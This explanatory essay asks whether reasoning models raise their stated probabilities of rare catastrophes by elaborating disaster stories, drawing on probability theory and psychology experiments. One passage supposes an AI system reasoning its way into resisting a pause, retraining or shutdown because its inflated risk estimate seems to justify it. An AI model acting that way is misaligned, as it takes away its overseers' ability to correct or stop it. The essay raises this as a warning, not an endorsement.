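# Whether AI models talk themselves into higher probabilities of catastrophe during long reasoning

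## The question, and why small probabilities are sensitive to it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a working text, called the chain of thought, before it gives its answer. When someone asks a reasoning model how likely a catastrophe is, it may write pages about how the catastrophe would happen before it states a number. The question is whether writing those pages raises the number when the model has received no new information and nobody is trying to persuade it.

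The catastrophes people worry about most tend to have small probabilities. If long reasoning raises a model's probability estimates, the increase would be hardest to see when the probability is small, and that is also where it could change a decision the most.

### How a reasoning model arrives at a number

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the two stages in which developers usually make a reasoning model. An existing language model first learns to imitate worked solutions. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In the resulting chains of reasoning, the model typically sets out the problem, breaks it into parts, goes back over them, corrects some and settles on an answer. Estimating the probability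 of a one-in-a-million event is poorly suited to this kind of training, because a single outcome gives almost no evidence about whether the estimate was good.

A model's reasoning can affect its final number because the model produces each token from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a model's stated confidence in an answer. Given a question *x*, the model writes a reasoning trace *r*, an answer *a* and a confidence *c*, where *c* comes from a distribution π(*c* | *x*, *r*, *a*) that depends on all the text before it. A model produces a probability of catastrophe the same way, so if its reasoning contains a vivid account of the disaster, that account is part of the input to the number.

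The formula doesn't determine whether the probability rises or falls, since a chain full of reasons why the disaster would fizzle out also counts as input. The effect might also be slight. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models that re-checked their reasoning mostly confirmed the answer they already had, and other work in which the written chain diverged from the computation inside the model. So the probability could be more or less fixed before the model starts writing its reasoning.

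Users can control how much a model reasons through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and gives the length of the hidden reasoning as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar scale for Claude models and calls effort "soft guidance", meaning that Claude may skip reasoning on an easy question at any level.

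This makes effort an awkward tool for studying this question. A researcher who turns it up gets more reasoning on average, but cannot choose whether the model uses the extra tokens to describe the disaster or to argue that it is unlikely. OpenAI does not release its models' raw chains of thought, so the researcher cannot check them to find out. The researcher may also lack a baseline without reasoning, because GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none".

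Researchers can get a probability from a model by asking for one. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent models a single message with a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Kauk asked for a best estimate between 0 and 1, adding "Use as many decimal places as you need," and for a range that the model was 90% confident contained the probability. Here, "stated probability" means the number a model gives in reply, whether or not it reflects an inner belief. Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs".

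Stated probabilities are also noisy. Kauk ran every query five times, and only about 54% of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and settings. The rest came from the same model giving different numbers at the same setting.

### Self-inflation

Here is an invented chain of thought, far shorter than a real one. The model has to estimate the probability that a solar storm wipes out humanity within the next year.

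> This is very unlikely, perhaps 1 in 10 million. But how would it happen? A storm bigger than any on record burns out large transformers on several continents at once. Replacements take a year or more to build, and the factories that build them need power. Water pumps stop. Cities run short of food within weeks. Governments start fighting over what is left, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Every step here is plausible, so I shouldn't dismiss this. I'd say 1 in 100,000.

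The final probability is a hundred times the opening "1 in 10 million". Between the two, the model looked nothing up and received no messages, so all its information about transformers and food supplies came from its training. It added only elaboration, meaning causes, steps and concrete detail attached to a possible event. Self-inflation is a rise in a stated probability caused by the reasoner's own elaboration, with no new evidence and no outside persuader. A rise caused by a new report on transformer stocks, or by a user's arguments, would not be self-inflation.

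Not every rise that fits the definition is a mistake. The model may have overlooked a real route to disaster at first and be right to correct itself. The invented chain looks bad because it gives no probability for any step and moves from "every step is plausible" to a higher total. A story that needs all its steps can never be more probable than any one of them (the conjunction rule). A habit of ending higher would also be suspect, because a rational reasoner should not expect its estimate to rise on average (the martingale property).

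It is hard to show experimentally that elaboration caused a model's estimate to rise. Two estimates from one chain of reasoning are weak evidence, since the estimate might have risen anyway, and a second answer often differs from the first by chance. A clean test would put the same question to the same model many times, with and without the elaboration, and hold everything else fixed, including the amount of text. No known experiment has done this for probabilities anywhere near one in a million. The existing evidence comes from larger probabilities, from people, or from quantities that only resemble the probability of a catastrophe.

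### Three quantities that studies measure

Studies that seem to bear on self-inflation measure three different things. The first is the probability of an event, which in the solar-storm example is the chance that a storm ends humanity by any route. The second is the probability of one detailed story, such as the sequence with transformers, famine and war. The third is a model's confidence in its own answer, meaning the chance it assigns to that answer being correct.

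An experiment might show that adding detail makes a story seem more likely, but a reasoner could make that error about the story without changing its estimate for the event. A reasoner might also write a gripping story, correctly judge it to be very improbable, and still raise its estimate for the event because the story brought similar ones to mind. Researchers therefore have to ask about the event itself to learn whether its estimate changed.

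A model's confidence in its answer differs from the probability it gives to a disaster. Researchers commonly get a confidence figure by letting the model answer a question and then sending a follow-up such as "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", the wording in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a disaster will happen, and more reasoning raises its confidence in that answer from 99% to 99.9%. Its implied probability of disaster has then fallen from 1% to 0.1%. So even if long reasoning makes models overconfident, they could state lower risks.

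Data on models' stated confidence also come mostly from high probabilities. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Such results provide little evidence about how models handle probabilities below 0.00001.

Researchers must also choose which number to count as the model's confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four candidates: the probabilities the model internally assigns to possible next tokens, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, a percentage the model states, and hedging words such as "probably". These measures can disagree, and even one measure can change with the set-up. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and measured the probability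 of the answer's tokens in different contexts. The score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

When the answer is itself a probability, the best estimate is distinct from how sure one is of it. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) compares a coin that strong evidence shows to be fair with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but one can be far surer of that figure for the fair coin. A model's 90% range is meant to express this kind of sureness. Reasoning might widen the range without changing the best estimate, and that would not be self-inflation.

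### Scoring a probability, and the scale to use near zero

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example for answers, that a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Similarly, about one in a hundred events given a 1% chance should occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. For example, one who gives each of a hundred events a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated if exactly one happens.

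The Brier score measures the error of each forecast as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, then averages these errors over all forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Neither Brier scores nor calibration checks are much use for very rare events. If the solar storm does not come, a forecast of 1 in 10 million has a Brier score of 0.00000000000001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 has one of 0.0000000001. Both are zero to nine decimal places, although one forecast is a hundred times the other. Checking calibration would take an enormous record of comparable cases, and no such record exists for human extinction. Among 300,000 cases, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about three events and a true rate of 1 in 10 million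 most likely produces none.

The difference is easier to see in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called the odds multiplier. If the evidence is four times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, the multiplier is four, and odds of 1 to 4 become even odds, or a probability of 50%. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a factor means adding that factor's logarithm to the log-odds. In base 10, even odds have log-odds of 0, odds of 100 to 1 have log-odds of 2, and each further factor of ten adds 1.

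The invented chain moved from log-odds of about −7 to about −5, a rise of 2 and an odds multiplier of 100. The same multiplier looks very different depending on where it starts:

| Starting probability | After an odds multiplier of 100 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 81.7 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 49.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.0 |
| 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.00099 |

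Anyone would notice if a model talked itself from 10% to 92%. The change in the last row is negligible in percentage points, but justifying it would take equally strong evidence. A study that reports average changes in percentage points could therefore find "no effect" even if its models multiplied their smallest estimates many times over.

Log scales also have a weakness, which is that zero has no logarithm. The same problem arises in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) for a different quantity, the frequency of very rare model outputs. Earlier work had measured squared error in log space, which is undefined for an estimate of exactly zero. Models asked about a remote catastrophe may well answer "0". Kauk plots stated probabilities on a log scale but puts everything at or below 0.1% at the bottom of the axis. That is sensible for answers that cluster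 around 10%, but it would hide the entire solar-storm example.

### What a hundredfold change does to a decision

Lundgren and Stefánsson define risk as the probability of a bad outcome times its severity. With 8 billion lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 10 million gives an expected loss of 800 lives, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives 80,000. Suppose a precaution would remove the danger entirely but would itself cause 10,000 expected deaths. At the lower probability it would do far more harm than good, while at the higher one it would save eight lives for each one lost. A chain of thought that raises the estimate from the lower probability to the higher one therefore changes whether the precaution is worth taking.

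Some people would stop this by ignoring very small probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes the usual procedure, which is to round such probabilities to zero and then maximise expected value over what remains. *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* mentions two proposed cut-offs: 1 in 10,000, which Buffon took from the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a very conservative cut-off, because people routinely insure against risks larger than that and consider it ordinary prudence.

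A cut-off protects a decision from stories whose probability stays below it, but it magnifies the effect of inflation when a story's probability rises past it. With a cut-off of one in a million, the solar storm counts for nothing at the start of the chain of reasoning and for 80,000 lives at the end. Condorcet's cut-off produces the same jump, but the storm stays below Buffon's throughout, so whether the self-inflation affects the decision depends on which cut-off is used.

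Lundgren and Stefánsson relay an objection to cut-offs from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asks why we should ignore a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. Peterson's own answer is that the threshold is vague. That explains how to treat such a tiny difference, but it helps little when an estimate rises a hundredfold, from a tenth of the threshold to ten times the threshold. Another reason Lundgren and Stefánsson reject cut-offs is that applying one to each small group separately can permit a risk that is almost certain to kill someone in the population as a whole.

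The arithmetic matters when an AI system has to decide whether to accept human correction, such as a pause, retraining or shutdown. If the system weighed each request against the disaster that complying might allow, its estimate could rise from 800 expected deaths to 80,000 as it reasoned, and it could decide to resist without having learned anything new. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude "may convince itself" through plausible-looking steps that an unusual action is justified, and it prohibits actions that would clearly and substantially undermine the company's oversight, however compelling the argument for them seems.

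## When thinking alone may change a probability

A reasoner can also convince itself of something true through plausible-looking steps, as mathematicians regularly do, so a rule against ever changing a probability by thinking alone would be too strict. Probability theory permits some changes and forbids others, whether the probability is tiny or large. It sets a standard for reasoners but doesn't show whether language models meet it.

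### The probability of a story

By the conjunction rule, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. This is because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is at most 1.

If a story of catastrophe has five steps, and each has a probability of one half given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Adding a sixth step, also with a probability of one half, lowers this to about 1.6%. Every added detail that could have turned out otherwise makes the story less likely, but people in experiments often judge the more detailed story more likely.

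A story that ends in catastrophe also sets a minimum probability for the catastrophe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the general law that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). The story implies the catastrophe, so a reasoner who gives the story 3% cannot consistently give the catastrophe 0.1%. If a model starts at 0.1% and then sincerely gives each of the story's five steps a probability of one half, it has contradicted itself, because those steps give the story about 3%. The model could raise its total to at least 3% or decide that one half was far too high, and the law doesn't determine which. If an event had a probability of 1 in 10 million and could happen only by this route, the five steps would have to average about 4% each.

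### Why expected changes must cancel out

The martingale property means that a rational reasoner expects no net change in a probability when updating it, whatever its starting value. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) writes this as E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0, where b_prior is the probability before an update, Δb is the change, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The paper uses this property to test for belief entrenchment, treating the beginning of a chain of thought as the prior and its end as the updated belief.

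The property follows from the law of total expectation. Let A be the catastrophe, and let e stand for each of the things the reasoner might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be the case. After learning e, the reasoner's probability will be P(A | e). Its average, weighted by how likely each e is, comes to

Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A),

which is the probability it has already. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet did it must already believe that Miss Scarlet did it.

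Further thought can sometimes raise a probability sharply without any error in reasoning. Suppose a model puts the probability of a disaster at 1%, and estimates a one-in-ten chance that further thought will raise it to 5.5% and a nine-in-ten chance that it will fall to 0.5%. The average is 0.55% + 0.45% = 1%, the same as the starting probability, so the rise to 5.5% is acceptable when it happens. But a rational reasoner should expect a hundredfold rise no more than one time in a hundred, because more frequent rises would push the average above the starting point even if the probability fell to zero every other time. So the jump from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 in the solar-storm example could be legitimate once, but not as the usual result of thinking about solar storms.

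The changes have to average zero in probability, but not in log-odds. In the example just given, the model's log-odds rise by about 0.76 in a tenth of cases and fall by about 0.30 in the rest, an average fall of about 0.2. Log-odds are otherwise the better scale near zero, but a researcher who averages them should expect even a perfectly rational reasoner to drift slightly downwards on small probabilities. An average rise therefore understates how far a model has departed from rational reasoning, since the baseline is a slight fall.

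The average in the proof is also based on the reasoner's own probabilities. An outsider who compares a model's first and last estimates over many questions might find a rise because the first guesses were too low and thinking corrected them. A model that could recognise this tendency in itself should start with a higher estimate.

### What a limited reasoner can discover

A model that only thinks makes no new observations, so under standard probability theory it has no reason to change its probabilities. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner is already certain of every logical truth and has drawn every consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, any rise in the probability of catastrophe that came from thinking alone would be a mistake.

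No actual reasoner is like that. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. Thinking won't help us predict the output if it depends on a coin toss we did not see. But if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, they write, "reasoning in isolation can and should change our beliefs", because we can calculate the digit. They call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical, and note that practical problems usually mix the two. Estimating the risk of human extinction involves both. Whether a giant solar storm will come next year is an empirical question, but some of its effects would follow from facts about power grids and food supplies that a model may have learned but never put together.

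Work on information theory also supports the idea that a long chain of thought may extract something a quick answer misses. In the classical theory, applying a fixed procedure to existing data cannot add information. Yet *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman play starting from little more than the rules of its games. The paper resolves this tension by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power, for whom computation can create information. However, a particular chain of thought may not have extracted anything, and the output of a pseudorandom number generator also looks new to a limited observer.

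*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a precise model of how a reasoner can learn by thinking. Each reasoner has a set of "personally possible" worlds, those it has not yet ruled out by observation, logic or anything else. Some of them may be logically impossible without the reasoner having noticed. A student who is new to truth tables can rationally be unsure of a complicated tautology and become surer as she fills in the rows, because each row rules out worlds that were personally possible for her before.

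Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". A reasoner who has not noticed this has eight personally possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and may rationally give C a lower probability than A. Noticing what C means rules out four of these worlds, so the probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If the reasoner also sees that A and B cannot both be true, the probability of C must equal the sum.

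Suppose a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.10%, counting only the routes it identified first. As it reasons further, it identifies another route, which has a probability of 0.05% and does not overlap with the others. The correct estimate is then 0.15%. This 50% increase fits the definition of self-inflation, but it makes the estimate more accurate by including a route the model had overlooked.

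The example works only if the first estimate left out the new route. Careful forecasters often include an allowance for routes nobody has thought of. If 0.05% of the original 0.10% was such an allowance, the new route may account for all of it, leaving the total unchanged. Philosophers who study "awareness growth", or coming to consider new possibilities, disagree about how to treat these allowances. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it would need defective "catch-all" propositions to handle such cases. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* takes the standard arguments for how to respond to evidence and applies them to newly noticed possibilities. These arguments support the same rule for evidence but several different rules for awareness growth, and the paper concludes that our response to it is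 "considerably less rigorously constrained". So a model that finds a new route may have no single correct way to revise its estimate.

However, discoveries made during reasoning cannot justify a habit of ending with a higher probability. Garrabrant and colleagues study a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it thinks. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and require that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. If prices reliably rose with further thought, a trader could make such profits by buying early and selling late. They prove from this requirement that the reasoner's probability today approximately equals the probability it expects to have after more thinking, a theorem they call No Expected Net Update.

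This is about the closest theoretical result to a martingale property for thinking alone. The guarantee holds only in the long run, over endless sequences of statements, with poor bounds on how soon it takes hold, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It does not cover a single estimate of one catastrophe, but the reasoning behind it still applies. If a reasoner knows that an hour of thought about solar storms nearly always turns up another way for everyone to die, its estimate in the first minute should already allow for that.

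### How invented details come to count as evidence

Evidence should multiply the odds of an event by more than 1 only if that evidence is more likely when the event is coming than when it is not. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) build a forecasting system on such multipliers in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. The system starts with a base probability, converts it to odds, applies one multiplier for each relevant factor, and converts the result back to a probability.

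Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 999, and writes a story about it with ten details. Each detail makes the catastrophe seem somewhat more real, so the model in effect doubles the odds each time. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which brings them to 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%.

All ten multipliers should have been 1 instead of 2. The model was describing a solar storm, so it was just as likely to write that transformers would burn out whether or not a real storm was coming. The details therefore leave the probability of the event at 0.1%, and they should lower the probability of the full story. If each detail has a probability of one half, given the catastrophe and the details before it, the full story has a probability of 0.1% ÷ 1,024, or about 1 in a million. The mistaken calculation overstates the probability of the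 event by a factor of about 500 and that of the story by a factor of about 500,000.

A model is unlikely to write out this sum and may do nothing like it internally, but the sum gives the size of the mistake if a story affects the final number the way evidence would. A model's own text can move its probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although repeating an answer provides no evidence about the question. These were everyday common-sense questions, so the drift is not evidence either way on whether a story of disaster raises a small probability.

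True details can also mislead if the model counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose large power transformers take more than a year to replace, and this fact justifies doubling the probability. The model mentions it, then adds that few spares exist, that the factories have long waiting lists and that grid operators could not restore power quickly. These four statements largely describe the same fact. Counting it once doubles a probability of 0.1% to 0.2%, but counting it four times multiplies the probability by 16, to 1.6%. If the original 0.1% came from an analysis that already assumed slow replacement, the multiplier should have been 1.

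Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary forecasting agents are prone to double counting because they list considerations in prose and then attach a number without showing how they got it. Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the event happens, one factor gives no further information about another. Their system therefore checks whether the base probability already covers each factor, and merges or drops factors that share a cause. On Polymarket, a prediction market, the system improved GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 compared with a standard agent that searches and reasons freely. The system also changes how the model searches and where its starting probability comes from, so we can't attribute the gain to the checks against double counting alone. The comparison also didn't involve remote catastrophes, since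 all the questions resolved in April and May 2026.

One-sided search can cause the same error even when the facts are real and independent of each other. If ten facts about solar storms each double the odds of catastrophe and ten others each halve them, together they leave the odds unchanged. A model that looks only for ways a catastrophe could happen will mostly find the first ten, and if it stops there, it will have multiplied the odds by 1,024. The remedy is to search for the other ten too, or at least to take into account how the facts were found, because a search for alarming facts about a well-studied danger will find some whether or not the danger is great.

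A model can also shift from "this could happen" to "this is likely", even though "could" fits any probability above zero. In the solar-storm chain, the model made this shift by using the word "plausible". If "plausible" means a 4% chance, five plausible steps multiply to about 1 in 10 million, which was the model's opening estimate. If it means 50%, they multiply to 3%. Because "plausible" can mean either, a string of plausible steps without numbers gives no reason to change the estimate.

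### When splitting an event makes the answer too low

Asking models to break a disaster into steps, put a probability on each and multiply, as someone worried about self-inflation might, can produce too low an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or a little under 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance at that point, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

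Yudkowsky finds three errors in typical arguments of this kind. People multiply the plain probability of each stage instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. They forget that the outcome might happen without some of the stages. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can bring the product as close to zero as they like by listing enough stages.

Treating dependent steps as independent can produce a large error. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and the probability of each depends on whether governments are fragile or robust, with a 50% chance of either. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if governments are fragile and a 10% chance if they are robust. The overall probability of each step is therefore 50%, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. The correct figure is ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵, or about 30%, because once the first step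 or two have happened, governments are probably fragile and the remaining steps are likely. A model that started at 3% and worked this out while thinking would be right to raise its estimate to 30%.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason in stages at all, which seems too strong. One wrong forecast cannot show that 2% was unreasonable in August 2015, and the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low advance probability may have been defensible. The implied 25% after four successes does look mistaken. Yudkowsky had also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy? (2016)* that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them very unlikely. He granted that when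 people only imagine several surprising stages succeeding, it is hard for them to update as far as they would after seeing it happen. But he defended the method as a guard against overoptimistic planning, and pointed out that businesses routinely use it, with fair success, to estimate how many potential customers will buy.

The preference for middling probabilities matters most for remote catastrophes, where it makes estimates too high. It made Trump's nomination look too unlikely because the true chances at each stage were probably well above one half. For an event with a 1 in 10 million chance, the true chances at each step are mostly very low, so middling guesses are too high. A reasoner who never goes below 10% for any step cannot get a five-step story below 1 in 100,000, however absurd the story is. Listing separate routes to the catastrophe makes this worse because their probabilities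 are added together. Twenty routes with a one-in-a-million chance each total 0.002%, but a reasoner who never goes below 0.01% for any route will get at least 0.2%, which is a hundred times too high.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Thinking can properly raise a probability of catastrophe by uncovering a neglected route or a link between steps, or properly lower it by uncovering an obstacle. Mistakes in reasoning can also push it either way, so the direction can't be predicted from theory alone. To find out what happens in models, a researcher has to compare runs with and without elaboration, and the runs must match in more than the model, the question and the amount of text.

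The runs being compared also need the same information. If only the elaborating runs consider routes to disaster, they might give a higher probability because they found a route the others missed. A researcher could reduce this problem by turning off search tools and giving every run the same list of routes and the same facts about each, so that elaboration adds little beyond vivid detail and a sequence of events. Some runs should write an equally long and concrete account of how the disaster fails to happen, because a comparison with runs that write nothing cannot separate the effect of a disaster story from the effect of writing at length.

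The final question should use the same wording in every run and allow very small probabilities as answers. The baseline should come from separate runs.

In such a design, the researcher chooses which story the model writes, so the assignment has no bearing on whether the catastrophe will happen. The martingale property then implies that a rational model's average probability should be the same whether it has described the disaster, described how it fails to happen, or written about something else. Its average log-odds may still differ between the groups if one kind of writing spreads the answers more widely, so the researcher would need to report results on both scales.

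## Experiments in which people imagined or explained an outcome

Psychologists have run experiments with a similar design on people since the 1970s. They assign each person an outcome, ask the person to imagine it or explain how it could happen, and then ask how likely it is. The person makes up the story and receives no new facts, so these experiments are the closest human parallel to a model that writes its own account of a disaster. The parallel is imperfect because the experimenter chooses the outcome, and because most of the outcomes, such as election wins and sports titles, are far more probable than human extinction.

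### Imagining a win

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also explained how the win came about, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

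In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game (a prestigious match after the regular season), but the two groups' predicted win-loss records did not differ. If imagining a good season had changed how strong the students thought the team was, the predicted record should have changed too.

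Which candidate a student imagined winning was unrelated to who would win, so by the martingale property rational students would have given Carter the same average chance in both groups. Students who imagined Carter winning may have thought of real strengths in his campaign, but their search was one-sided because they would have thought of Ford's strengths if Carroll had assigned them Ford. The gap between the groups does not show how much imagining a winner changed either group's predictions.

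Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) extended the finding to events in people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, first published in 1985) describes the results. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The cable result is weak evidence about probability judgments, because imagining something pleasant may make people want it more.

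### How large the shift is

In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans detailed information on the seven teams in one division of the National League (*Multiple Explanation*, 1995). A control group made predictions right away. Another group first imagined that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had finished first, and wrote down evidence that might explain it. On average, the control group gave the Expos a 46% chance of winning the division, and the group that had explained an Expos win gave them 69%.

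Based on these averages, the explanation multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The same multiplier would raise a probability of 1 in 10 million to 2.6 in 10 million, a much smaller increase than the hundredfold rise in the solar-storm example. But the experiment doesn't show that the multiplier would be the same near zero. The estimate is also rough, since each of the six groups had only about 19 fans. Among those who explained only an Expos win, fans who knew more about baseball tended to give lower probabilities (a correlation of −0.41), so knowledge may offer some protection against the effect.

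The baseline was probably too high. The control group ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about level with the Expos and thought four other teams had a fair chance, which is hard to reconcile with 46% for the Expos alone. The estimate was possibly inflated because Hirt and Markman had asked about the Expos by name. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, found that naming an outcome in a question is enough to make people greatly overestimate its probability. They told 30 students about a task in which people hear a word and say the first word that comes to mind. The students then saw pairs of words and estimated what percentage of people would answer the first word with the second. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average was 9.4%.

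Asking a model for the probability that a solar storm ends humanity also names the outcome. If models share this tendency, the question alone could make the estimate too high before any reasoning begins. This would not be self-inflation, and comparing short reasoning with long reasoning would not reveal it.

Asking people to explain an outcome could also hint that the researcher expects it. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the fans in the instructions that nobody yet knew who would win. Hirt and Markman also describe an early experiment by Ross and colleagues (1977), who gave people psychiatric patients' case histories and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as suicide. People knew that the event was hypothetical but still rated it more likely after explaining it. Even so, a request to explain an outcome always leaves some room for a hint, whereas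 a model that starts describing a disaster unprompted has had no such request.

In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining a possible relationship changed students' estimates of it but had little effect on their confidence in those estimates. The 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, whose answers to a test of risk-taking showed no connection between taking risks and doing well. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success. Those who explained the opposite estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. All the groups rated their confidence at around 8 on a 13-point scale. The baseball fans who explained an Expos win did become more confident, but Hirt and Markman had asked them specifically about their predictions for the Expos.

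### Ease of imagining, or treating the story as true

Carroll attributed his results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an outcome likely when it comes to mind easily. Imagining a Carter victory makes it easier to bring to mind later, so it seems more likely. This would account for the finding that explaining the win had no effect beyond that of imagining it.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed the experiments and confirmed that people who explain or imagine a possibility generally become more confident that it is true. Koehler gives a different reason for this. To carry out the task, people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and check how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. Doing so changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they evaluate the evidence, in ways that favor the possibility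 over its alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

Something similar may happen when a model tries to explain how a catastrophe would occur. For example, the fact that electrical transformers are slow to replace is consistent with a solar storm ending humanity, but equally consistent with a future in which no such storm comes. A model that has temporarily assumed the disaster may check only whether the fact is consistent with the disaster.

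Outcomes that are hard to imagine help to separate the two accounts. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine an outcome, it should seem less likely when they struggle to imagine it. Consistent with this, Sherman and colleagues found that people who imagined contracting a disease judged it more likely when it was easy to imagine and less likely when it was hard. Koehler's account can explain this result only if people who struggle to build a story conclude that the hypothesis fits the evidence badly. Difficulty may do little to restrain language models' estimates, because models can write a fluent story about almost anything, but experiments on people can't establish that.

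### Explaining a second outcome

Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy. After explaining an Expos win, some of the baseball fans explained how a different team could finish first. The second explanation removed the bias if the other team had a realistic chance:

| What the fans explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| Expos only | 68.6% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
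| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

The control group expected the Marlins, a new team, to finish last. Fans who explained how the Marlins could win, as well as how the Expos could, were almost as convinced of an Expos victory as if they had explained only that victory.

Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs win did not significantly improve that team's predicted ranking. The Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, moved up instead. Hirt and Markman conclude that a believable second explanation prompts people to consider further outcomes, including ones they weren't asked to explain. The result also counts against the idea that the fans were just following hints, because in that case they would have ranked the Cardinals or the Cubs higher.

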